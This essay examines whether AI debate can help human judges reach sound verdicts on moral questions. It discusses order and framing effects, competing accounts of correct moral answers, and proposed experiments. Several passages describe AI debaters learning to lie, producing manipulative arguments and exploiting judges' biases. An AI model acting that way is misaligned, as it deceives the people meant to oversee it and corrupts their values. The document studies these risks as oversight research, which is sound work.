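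Free-text verdicts should therefore be a useful precaution in debates with AI judges. However, they change only the form of the answer, so a judge may still react differently to "200 saved" and "400 dead".

These results also make it harder to say what an AI judge's moral views are. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (2025) reports that biases had confounded earlier findings about models' moral preferences. Researchers who want to know whether a judge already agrees with one debater would need to ask the question in several forms. Otherwise, they might mistake a tendency to answer "no" for an opinion about promises.

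### Order effects on factual questions

Order effects can occur in any kind of judgment, including moral judgment. Hogarth and Einhorn's belief-adjustment model describes how people revise any belief as they receive evidence one piece at a time. They adjust their current belief up or down with each new piece. According to *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990), the model predicts no order effect when all the evidence points the same way.

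A simple rule of this kind shows why order matters when evidence conflicts. Suppose an auditor starts out 50% confident that a company's accounts are accurate. A reassuring document moves that confidence halfway to 100%, and a worrying one moves it halfway to 0%. If the reassuring document comes first, confidence rises to 75% and then falls to 37.5%. If the worrying document comes first, confidence falls to 25% and then rises to 62.5%. The auditor reads the same two documents in both cases but ends up leaning toward whichever came last.

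Now suppose both documents are reassuring, and the weaker one closes only a fifth of the distance to 100%. The auditor's confidence goes from 50% to 75% to 80% if the stronger document comes first, and from 50% to 60% to 80% if the weaker one does. The final confidence is the same in both orders, as the model predicts.

*Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) tested these predictions. The most recent evidence had too much influence when pieces of evidence conflicted, and the effect grew when they were further apart. The effect remained significant even after training meant to help people with the task.

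Factual and moral debates both present the judge with conflicting evidence, so we should expect the last argument to have some extra influence in both. None of the studies above gave the same people matched factual and moral questions, so they don't show which kind of judgment shifts more. Schwitzgebel and Cushman suggest studying whether these effects extend to philosophers' judgments about subjects such as formal logic.

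The clearer difference is that on factual questions, researchers can tell which order misled people once they know the answer. If the company's accounts turn out to be false, the order that left the auditor at 62.5% was the misleading one. Over many audits, researchers could measure how often each order misleads people and by how much, then choose the better order or adjust for the error. If one order of arguments leads a judge to think a law is just and the other leads the same judge to think it unjust, we may be able to say that at least one verdict is mistaken, as McDonald and colleagues do about equivalent frames. But as with the shifting weights for health and liberty, the conflict doesn't show which one.

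### Balancing the order

One remedy is to have both debaters write their arguments at the same time, so that neither can tailor a reply to the other. Such tailoring may explain part of the second speaker's advantage in AI debates on subjective questions. But the judge still has to read one argument first. By the auditor's rule above, the argument read second will have more influence, even if its author never saw the other one.

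Another remedy is to run the debate in both orders and average the results. Each order needs a different judge, or a fresh copy of an AI judge, because a judge who has already given a verdict may repeat it. Suppose one debater supports an opt-out law for organ donation and wins with probability 0.70 when she speaks last and 0.40 when she speaks first. The average is 0.55, so she has a slight advantage after accounting for speaking order.

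One version of the question might ask whether the country should "let everyone be a donor unless they decline", and another whether it should "take organs from people who never agreed". Suppose the first wording adds 0.10 to her chance of winning in either order and the second subtracts 0.10.

| Wording | She speaks last | She speaks first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
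| "Unless they decline" | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| "Never agreed" | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.45 |

One debater usually wins with one wording and usually loses with the other, even though both debaters speak last equally often. The order effect is larger than the wording effect, but balancing the speaking order does not reduce the wording effect.

The result depends on the size of the wording effect. The gap in this example is 20 points, about what we would expect from the uncorrected estimate by McDonald and colleagues. With a 9-point gap, close to their corrected estimate, the averages would be 0.595 and 0.505, and she would remain slightly ahead under either wording. A side that begins at 0.70 on average would stay ahead under either wording with both gaps.

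We could also average over the wordings, which brings her back to 0.55 with the two in the table. But a two-sided debate has only two speaking orders, whereas there is no complete list of ways to describe organ donation. If researchers used five wordings, of which four subtracted 0.10 and one added 0.10, her average would be 0.49 and she would lose more often than she won. They could ask supporters and opponents of the law to write equal numbers of wordings, which seems fairer, but one side may be better at writing persuasive questions.

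Averaging also hides how often the judges disagree. In the original wording, if the two judges decide independently, the supporter of the law wins in both orders with probability 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.28, and her opponent does so with probability 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18. In the remaining 54% of cases, the verdict depends on the order. A more cautious rule would accept a verdict only if the same side won in both orders, and otherwise treat the question as unsettled.

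This rule would discard more than half of the debates and would not remove the influence of wording. With "unless they decline", the supporter would win both debates 40% of the time and her opponent 10% of the time. With "never agreed", the supporter would win both 18% of the time and her opponent 28%. Developers could also require agreement across wordings, but this would settle even fewer questions.

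### Can an opponent remove a framing effect?

There is good reason to expect debate to help with framing, because a debater who is disadvantaged by a description has an incentive to challenge it, whereas an ordinary questionnaire includes no opponent to do so. If one side says that a programme will save 200 of 600 people, the other can point out that 400 will die, and the judge can confirm by subtraction that both descriptions are accurate. However, a limited search found no experiment in which an opponent pointed out a frame to a judge.

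The philosophers provide the closest evidence, and it is mostly discouraging. About 62% of them said they were familiar with framing effects, but they were affected about as much as the rest. Asking them to think about other ways of describing the case did not help either. However, someone who knows that wording can influence people may still need to see the other description of a particular case to correct for it.

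The second problem switched the wording, so participants who had first read about lives saved now read about deaths, and vice versa. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that answers to the second problem were closer to an even split. Their reported odds ratios imply that roughly 60% of all participants chose the gamble in the second problem under either wording. In the first problem, about 82% chose it under one wording and 39% under the other.

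This result could mean that the framing effect disappeared, or that participants were trying to stay consistent with their first answers. If everyone had repeated their first answer, only 39% of those who now read about deaths would have taken the gamble. If the first problem had had no influence, 82% would have. The actual figure was about 60%, halfway between the two, so the new wording could have affected people as much as before while their earlier answers influenced them in the opposite direction. The two problems also described different disasters, and nobody told the participants that the wordings were equivalent.

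Many people gave different answers even when they judged both of the equivalent descriptions. In the experiments of this kind that McDonald and colleagues found, the average effect was d = 0.67. The researchers warn against comparing this with the 0.50 from experiments where separate groups each judged one version, because the two calculations divide by different quantities.

An opponent could also tell the judge that the descriptions are equivalent and that the answers should match. A judge who accepts this still has to decide which answer to give in both cases. Subtracting 200 from 600 shows that the two descriptions fit the same programme, but it doesn't show whether saving 200 people for certain is better than gambling on saving everyone. The judge might choose after careful thought, or might keep the answer that the first wording suggested.

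People may also disagree about whether two descriptions are equivalent. Schwitzgebel and Cushman discuss David Mandel's suggestion that readers take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400. If so, it could be rational to choose differently depending on the wording. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt that this explains their results, because experts would probably know that the numbers were meant to be exact. In a debate, the two sides could remove the ambiguity by agreeing to say "exactly 200".

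Some wording changes are harder to dismiss as irrelevant. In one experiment that Demaree-Cotton reviews, a person can save a group of captives by shooting one of them. When the story was about "you", 19% of people without philosophical training thought there was a moral obligation to shoot, compared with 53% when it was about "Jim". The difference was reversed among philosophers, at 36% for "you" and 9% for "Jim". Some researchers treat the change of person as an irrelevant frame, but Demaree-Cotton thinks it may be relevant because people know things about their own motives and abilities that they don't know about Jim's.

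A debater could exploit this uncertainty by dismissing a relevant fact as mere framing. When the opponent of the organ donation law mentions "people who never agreed," the supporter can call the phrase loaded. But the lack of consent is also the main objection to the law, so a judge who ignores the phrase may also ignore the objection. Any wording the supporter offers instead will have its own associations, and if she speaks last, it will be the last description the judge reads.

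Researchers could test whether debate reduces wording effects without knowing the correct moral verdict. They could give judges one of two equivalent wordings and, in half of the debates, have the opponent state the other wording and explain why it is equivalent. If verdicts differed between the wordings by 20 points without the explanation and by 5 points with it, the explanation would have removed most of the effect. The researchers would also need to ask judges for their reasons, because the gap could shrink if judges understood the equivalence or if the two wordings influenced them in opposite directions.

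## What could count as a correct verdict, and how to test for it

Researchers can test whether debate removes a wording effect without knowing which verdict is right, but to test whether debate leads to better verdicts, they need an account of what makes a verdict better. Writers on AI and ethics have offered at least four such accounts, and which experiments are worth running depends on the account.

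### Right answers that don't depend on the judge

Moral realists, such as the philosopher David Enoch, hold that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. On this view, a country that adopts the wrong organ donation law makes much the same kind of mistake as someone who miscounts the primes below a billion.

Moral realism gives the most direct reason to apply factual results to value questions. Many people once defended slavery, often with false claims about enslaved people and principles they would not have accepted if applied to themselves. A good opponent in a debate can expose both. If debate helps judges recognize the flaws in bad arguments about masks and supersonic aircraft, a realist can hope that it would also have helped them recognize the flaws in arguments for slavery.

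This hope depends on whether judging arguments is a general skill, which *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* treats as an open question. Irving and Askell note that expertise often fails to carry over, but they think the ability to evaluate arguments might. Researchers could test part of this now by having the same people judge debates about stories, physics and medicine. If the best judges of story debates were only average at judging physics debates, we would have little reason to expect their skill to extend to ethics.

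Judges also need something to check. If our moral intuitions don't respond to moral truths, moral debates might be like the debate about a hidden coin. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, discuss arguments that natural selection shaped at least some of our values in a way that makes them unreliable. For example, people who favoured their own children tended to leave more descendants, whether or not their children mattered more than other people's. A judge who feels that their own children matter more may accept any argument that builds on that intuition, and so may both debaters.

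A realist can reply that evolution also left us with poor intuitions about probability, and we learned to correct those. But we could check those intuitions by rolling dice and counting the results. The realist needs to explain what we could check moral intuitions against.

### What the judge would conclude on reflection

Irving and Askell leave open whether objective moral truths exist, but say that developers cannot yet train AI systems on them. They suggest instead treating the right answer as the one a judge would give with all the knowledge in the world, unlimited time to think, and someone to point out the judge's biases in a way that helps the judge avoid them.

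Reflective equilibrium, a term the philosopher John Rawls made famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), is the state in which a person's principles and judgments fit together. A judge who hasn't reached it may believe, for example, that nobody should use a person's body without consent, but also support compulsory post-mortems after suspicious deaths. She could drop her support for the post-mortems or decide that consent matters less after death. Her choice will affect what she thinks about organ donation.

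On this account, the purpose of debate is to bring a judge in an hour to the verdict she would reach after years of thought. Two judges can reach different verdicts without either being mistaken. Factual experiments are relevant because someone with unlimited knowledge would have no false beliefs, and debate has helped people correct some of their false beliefs. But the experiments do not show whether debate brings people's principles closer to those they would accept on reflection.

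One objection is that a person can be consistent and still be wrong. A judge who thinks prisoners deserve cruelty might adjust her other beliefs to match and reach a stable equilibrium. A realist would say she has made a mistake. Someone who defines right answers by reflection must either show that more information would change her mind or accept that cruelty is the right answer for her.

Irving and Askell quote Robert Sugden, who denies that a person is "a neoclassically rational entity" inside a psychological shell that causes errors. If he is right, we can't find out what people really value just by removing their biases. A father's preference for his own daughter, for example, might be a bias or one of the values we want to find. Irving and Askell respond that debate does not require people to have consistent values, because a conversation can make sense even when the judge relies on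 intuition and emotion. But they add that it is not obvious that debate works under these conditions.

Some correct answers also depend on the community. In a trust game, one player gives money to another, who decides how much to return. Irving and Askell suggest that the correct amount might be at least half in one community and something else in another. A stranger might not discover the local norm by reflection alone, but could learn it by asking earlier players how much people *should* return.

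### Reflection that can end in different places

In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) questions whether an ideal version of a person gives us a definite answer. He imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. It wants to fill the world with complicated patterns of light that he cannot understand, while he would prefer happy puppies. It tells him that choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake, and he can't tell whether it has seen something important or its values have just become alien to his.

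He also describes a novel that reliably turns altruists into egoists without containing any false statement or logical error. An altruist might regard it as brainwashing before reading it, but afterwards she would think it had shown her a better way to live. Whether she should value her own interests or other people's then depends on whether full reflection includes reading the novel. The order in which people read things could matter too, even if they eventually read everything.

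We therefore need to know which process of reflection counts. Carlsmith considers three ways to choose one and finds problems with each:

- We could use the same process for everyone, for instance by giving them all the facts. But the facts don't tell people how much weight to give a simple principle when it conflicts with a strong intuition.
- We could let each person choose. But people may be undecided, or may choose a process that they would later regret.
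- We could use whatever process the ideal version of the person would choose. But we need a process to create the ideal version in the first place. The requirement is also too easy to meet, since someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips would approve of the brainwashing.

A debate is one such process, with its own starting point, order and time limit. If Carlsmith is right, two excellent debates could lead the same judge to different views, and she would go on to endorse whichever one she reached. Longer debates might not make the views converge.

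Reflection can be useful even if it leads to different answers on some questions. Carlsmith thinks that a person's possible ideal selves may agree on a lot, and that hardly any of them would want to spend their lives eating bricks. Suppose a judge has ten equally good ways to reflect. All ten lead her to condemn taking organs from living prisoners, but six lead her to support an opt-out organ donation law and four lead her to oppose it. Debate could still identify her verdict on taking prisoners' organs. On the donation law, the accurate answer would be that her view depends on how she reflects.

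One reader of the essay suggested moving in small steps, with the person endorsing each step before taking the next, and Carlsmith agreed that this was useful. Most people would rather decide about organ donation after a night's sleep, with correct figures and after hearing from someone who disagrees. We can use a debate that offers only this kind of help without assuming anything about vastly enhanced minds.

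### Settling the facts and leaving the rest to people

A more modest proposal is to use debate for the factual premises and let people decide the rest, or to have debate report that a question is undecided. Irving and Askell describe giving up on some types of question as "our most powerful intervention", because people who know where they judge badly can stop AI systems from pretending to have answers. Irving and Askell also consider inaction a fairly safe fallback. A government can usually delay a decision and gather more information, unlike a driver whose brakes have failed and who has to choose which way to swerve.

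In their 2018 proposal, Irving and colleagues would have judges let a debater win by saying that nobody can settle the question yet, but only if the debater defends this claim against the opponent. Their example is a game that may last too long for a 100-move debate to determine the winner. Alice says the game will last too long, and the two play it out, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to delay. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has shown that the debate could settle the question.

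They also show that an unanswered question doesn't always matter. Two people may never agree on whether animals have rights, but both may oppose a particular slaughterhouse because it would poison the river. If one debater claimed that the dispute over the slaughterhouse was undecidable, the other could rebut the claim by pointing out the harm to the river.

Current work on debate includes a strict version of this restriction. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) set out what a developer would need to show to argue that a system trained by debate is safe. In UK AISI's online version, they limit the system to questions about AI research and exclude those that involve value judgments, partly because they expect people to have less systematic bias in this domain. They also assume "good human input", meaning that people's answers reward correct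 claims reliably enough on the questions the system will face.

Excluding value judgments completely would be hard. The system is supposed to help developers prioritise research directions, which requires some view of what is worth knowing. One check in the sketch is whether a research paper is informative, and two competent reviewers could disagree about that. These judgments are milder than those in a debate about organ donation, but the system would still need people to make them.

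Ending a debate without a verdict can also favour one side. If the debate is about a proposed opt-out organ donation law, the existing law stays in force, and some patients may die waiting for organs. The new law's supporter would therefore need to convince the judge that the question is settled, while her opponent could win in practice by keeping it open. Debaters would also have to agree on how much disagreement makes a question undecided, which is partly a value judgment.

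### Could persuasive argument corrupt a judge's values?

So far we have assumed that argument usually improves a judge's thinking. Wei Dai warned in *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, a 2018 post on the Alignment Forum, that powerful AI systems could make people's thinking worse. Image classifiers often fail badly on slightly altered pictures, and Dai suspects that human values have similar weak points. An AI system trained to help people could find these weak points by accident. While trying to work out what people want most, it might produce moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive.

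Dai also thinks that manipulation is easier to train than protection against it. Developers can easily measure whether a person has adopted a new view, but not whether the argument was manipulative or informative. Debate training uses the judge's verdict as its reward, and that measurement would also be useful for training a manipulator.

Debate relies mainly on the opponent to protect the judge from manipulation. Irving and colleagues discuss an AI system that tries to talk the judge into doing something dangerous. They think a single short sentence is unlikely to achieve this, so keeping statements short gives the opponent time to warn the judge. This protection would fail if debaters won more often by making a more effective manipulative argument than by exposing their opponent's.

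The judge's own reasoning may help too. A reader of Dai's post replied that people can think slowly and recognise when they are out of their depth. Dai agreed that intuition and slow reasoning can check each other, but added that both can be wrong in the same way, with cults and conspiracy theories as possible examples. He doubted that these checks would hold up under much stronger pressure.

Another reader trusted gut feelings more than reflection. If someone's theory of society requires killing a whole class of people, the feeling that this is wrong should stop them. Judges could therefore refuse to accept any conclusion that horrifies them. That would prevent some disasters, but it would also protect prejudices. Interracial marriage once horrified many people, and an argument that overcame this feeling would have improved their values.

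A defender of debate has compared our moral concepts to Newtonian physics, which is reliable at the speeds and distances people have tested. Even before relativity, physicists could say roughly where that range ended. If people know where their moral ideas are reliable, a debater could win by showing that a question lies outside that range. The idea of consent works fairly well in a debate about organ donation, but it might not help much if someone made ten copies of a person's mind and the copies disagreed. This approach gives up some answers that an AI system might know, which could be a disadvantage in a competition against people who take more risks.

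It is also unclear what it means to corrupt someone's values. A realist can say the person has moved away from the truth, and a defender of reflective equilibrium can say the person has moved away from what they would conclude with more thought. If reflection has no single endpoint, persuasion is harder to distinguish from corruption. Carlsmith considers whether persuasion is suspect if it would have worked whatever its content, but notes that this would also cast doubt on people's love for their home town, since they would have loved another town if they had grown up there. Some harmful ideas might also persuade people only because of their content, so the two-sided test suggested earlier for political persuaders would not detect them.

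### Testing for known biases and against experts

Some tests require knowing only part of the correct answer. For example, we don't know whether an employer should call back a particular applicant, but most people agree that the applicant's name shouldn't affect the decision. Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers about 5,000 résumés with randomly assigned names. Otherwise identical résumés had a significantly different chance of a response depending on whether the name sounded White or African American. Irving and Askell suggest adding a few steps of debate to this experiment.

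Suppose judges working alone invite 60% of applicants with one kind of name and 50% with the other. If the figures after a debate were 56% and 54%, the gap would have shrunk from 10 points to 2. This can count as an improvement under all four accounts, so measuring the change in the gap is one of the most useful tests available.

But a judge who tossed a coin would also show no gap, so researchers should include strong and weak résumés and check that judges still prefer the strong ones. They should also check for overcorrection, since a judge who hears about racism in every debate might start to favour the other group. People who know they are in an experiment may also be more careful than the original employers, who did not know they were in one. Finally, the test is limited to biases that people already recognise, so it could not reveal a prejudice that everyone in the experiment shared,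 including the researchers.

Researchers could also compare lay judges' verdicts with expert opinion. Irving and Askell propose debates between two experts on a question with an agreed answer in their field, and they include ethics among the possible fields. They tried this informally with computer science. One debate was about how fast quantum computers can solve a class of logic problems, a question with no proven answer. Both debaters held the same belief, and one argued against it. All the judges correctly identified the honest debater. In an earlier debate, even the layperson who was present during it chose the liar, because of a misunderstanding about the question that the honest debater didn't notice.

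In ethics, this test is most valuable to a realist who thinks experts have found some of the right answers. It is hard to find questions on which experts mostly agree and the public doesn't, such as whether it is wrong to eat factory-farmed meat. Judges could also pass the test by trusting whichever debater sounds more academic. Researchers could reduce this risk by having both debaters write in the same style and banning appeals to authority.

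*Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk about debate experiments, points out that feedback after each debate also trains the judges. If researchers told judges what ethicists think, the judges might learn the habits of ethicists without getting better at weighing arguments. They might also pick up ethicists' weaknesses, since philosophers' judgments have also shown order and framing effects.

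### Testing whether verdicts are stable

If a judge's verdict depends on who spoke last or on which of two equivalent descriptions she read, it doesn't reflect a moral truth or her own settled view. Repeating a debate in both speaking orders and with several wordings is therefore relevant to every account of a correct verdict except one that uses debate only for facts. Even under that account, repeating the debate can show whether judges are treating a value question as settled when it isn't.

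Stable verdicts are not necessarily good ones. A judge who opposes every new law, or who always picks the side she started on, will give the same verdict in both orders and under any wording. When a debate does change judges' minds, researchers should check whether it changes them in the same direction each time.

Another test is whether the judge's opinion settles during a single debate. Irving and colleagues say debate is not working if each new statement still swings the judge to the other side at the end. Researchers can measure this by asking for the judge's opinion after every statement. For example, a judge's support for the opt-out law might go from 50% to 70%, then to 45%, 58%, 53% and 55%. The swings get smaller, so another argument would probably make little difference.

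A judge who followed the auditor's rule from the earlier example would never settle. If the two sides kept alternating, her confidence would end up switching between two thirds and one third. To settle, she would have to give later arguments less weight, perhaps because they contain less that is new.

But her confidence would also settle if she only counted arguments. If it were always the share of arguments so far that supported the law, it would go 100%, 50%, 67%, 50%, 60%, 50%, and slowly approach an even split, however good or bad the arguments were. A judge who stopped reading would settle even faster. To check for this, researchers could introduce a strong new argument after the judge's opinion has stopped moving and see whether she responds.

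Researchers could also run several separate debates on the same question for similar judges. If the judges' opinions settle in about the same place each time, there is probably something for the debates to converge on. If opinions settle in every debate but in very different places, this supports Carlsmith's doubts.

### Testing against the judge's own later view

Under reflective equilibrium, one test is to compare the verdict after a debate with what the judge thinks after long independent study. Nobody can study for an unlimited time, but a month of reading and discussion would partly approximate it. Irving and Askell suggest that one way to find good judges is to compare them with people who had more time to think.

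A high rate of agreement may mean little, because most people may not change their minds. Suppose 80 out of 100 people hold the same view before and after a month of study. A procedure that had no effect on anyone would still produce 80% agreement with their later views. If a debate moved 12 of the other 20 to their later view and moved 3 of the 80 away from theirs, agreement would rise to 89%, and all of the gain would come from the people whose minds study would have changed.

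Another problem with the test is that people who judge a debate before they study may spend the month looking for evidence that they were right. A separate group that studies without seeing a debate avoids this, but then researchers can compare only the groups, not the same people before and after study. It is best to use both designs. Even then, long study might deepen a prejudice that a short conversation would have challenged, and then a realist would trust the debate more.

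Researchers can also ask people months later whether they still endorse their verdict, after reminding them of the arguments and correcting any false claims. Brainwashing could still pass this test, because someone who has absorbed new values will judge the process by those values. For example, the reader of Carlsmith's egoist novel would approve of the novel.

Researchers could help test a verdict by asking each judge before the debate which influences she would welcome, such as new facts or an inconsistency in her own views, and which she would reject, such as flattery or a moving story about one patient. Afterwards, they could vary the debate for similar judges to find out what had changed their minds. If judges who said they didn't want to be swayed by a single story were swayed by one, the debate would fail by their own earlier standards, even if they were happy with the result. Holding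 judges to their earlier standards protects them from some influences, but it could also stop them from learning that a single story was worth their attention.

To test the more modest account, researchers should check whether the debates that end without a verdict are the ones that should. Irving and colleagues point out that we can see when debaters admit ignorance too often to be useful, but may not notice when they fail to admit it. Comparing the debates with the views of people who have studied the questions could help. If those people divide 95 to 5 on one question and 52 to 48 on another, debates should end undecided much more often on the second. But a procedure that merely predicted popular opinion would also pass this test, and in a society where almost everyone accepted slavery, it would have classed the question as settled.

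### An experiment that combines the tests

Since a bad procedure can pass each of these tests, an experiment should use several together and choose ones with different weaknesses. It could begin with four questions:

- whether a country should adopt an opt-out donation law, which depends partly on facts
- whom an employer should interview, with names swapped between résumés
- whether it is wrong to eat factory-farmed meat
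- whether a person should break a minor law to keep a promise, which may divide people even after long study

For each question, 2,000 people would give their initial view, take a short test on the relevant facts and say which influences they would welcome. Researchers would then randomly assign 400 of them to each of five conditions.

| Condition | What people receive | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Two AI systems argue and reply to each other | The method under test |
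| Separate cases | One written case for each side, of the same total length, with no replies | Shows whether the replies help |
| Consultancy | One AI adviser with a randomly assigned side | Shows how far one-sided persuasion moves people |
| Long study | Ten hours of reading and discussion over a month, without AI advisers | Gives a comparison with slower reflection |
| No help | Nothing | Shows how much views change by themselves |

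In the debate and separate-cases conditions, half of the people would read one side first and half the other. Half would also see one wording and half an equivalent one. Judges could answer that the question is undecided. Everyone would answer again after a month, when the long-study group had finished. Some of the debate and consultancy judges would also study for ten hours during that month, so that researchers could see whether they kept their verdicts.

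With 400 people in each group, a difference of about 7 percentage points between two groups would stand out from chance. The experiment would need 8,000 participants if each person answered one question. The long-study groups would cost the most because they require 16,000 hours of paid reading and discussion. A pilot could start with the donation law alone.

Suppose support for that law is 50% at first, 64% after long study, 54% after reading separate cases and 62% after a debate. Long study would have raised support by 14 points, debate by 12 and the separate cases by only 4. This would be good evidence that the replies helped, since people in both conditions read arguments of the same length. The evidence would be stronger if debate judges also did better on the facts, gave similar verdicts whichever order and wording they saw, and usually kept their view after studying.

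Before collecting data, researchers should state which results would count against carry-over. For example, debate might move people away from the views that others reach after long study, leave the gap between names unchanged, or produce verdicts that follow whichever side the judge read last. If debate did no better than separate cases, the information would still have helped people, but there would be no evidence that having an opponent did.

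The most worrying result would be if debate judges gave stable verdicts and endorsed them a month later, but held views far from those of the long-study group and did no better on the facts. A realist would want to know which group was right, and Carlsmith might say that both had reflected in legitimate ways. But the same result would also appear if Dai were right about persuasive argument corrupting people's values. Researchers could then check whether the judges had been moved by influences they had said they would reject.

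The results may also depend on the debaters' skill. Irving and Askell warn that honesty might win in an experiment with unpractised debaters, even though debaters with more practice would learn to lie successfully. The researchers should therefore train the AI debaters on the judges' immediate verdicts and run the experiment again. If the trained debaters persuade more people, but the name gap grows and fewer judges keep their verdicts after study, the training has taught the debaters to exploit the judges. Irving and Askell expect comparisons between methods to apply to future AI systems better than any single accuracy figure, so the most useful result may be whether debate keeps its advantage over separate cases as the debaters improve.
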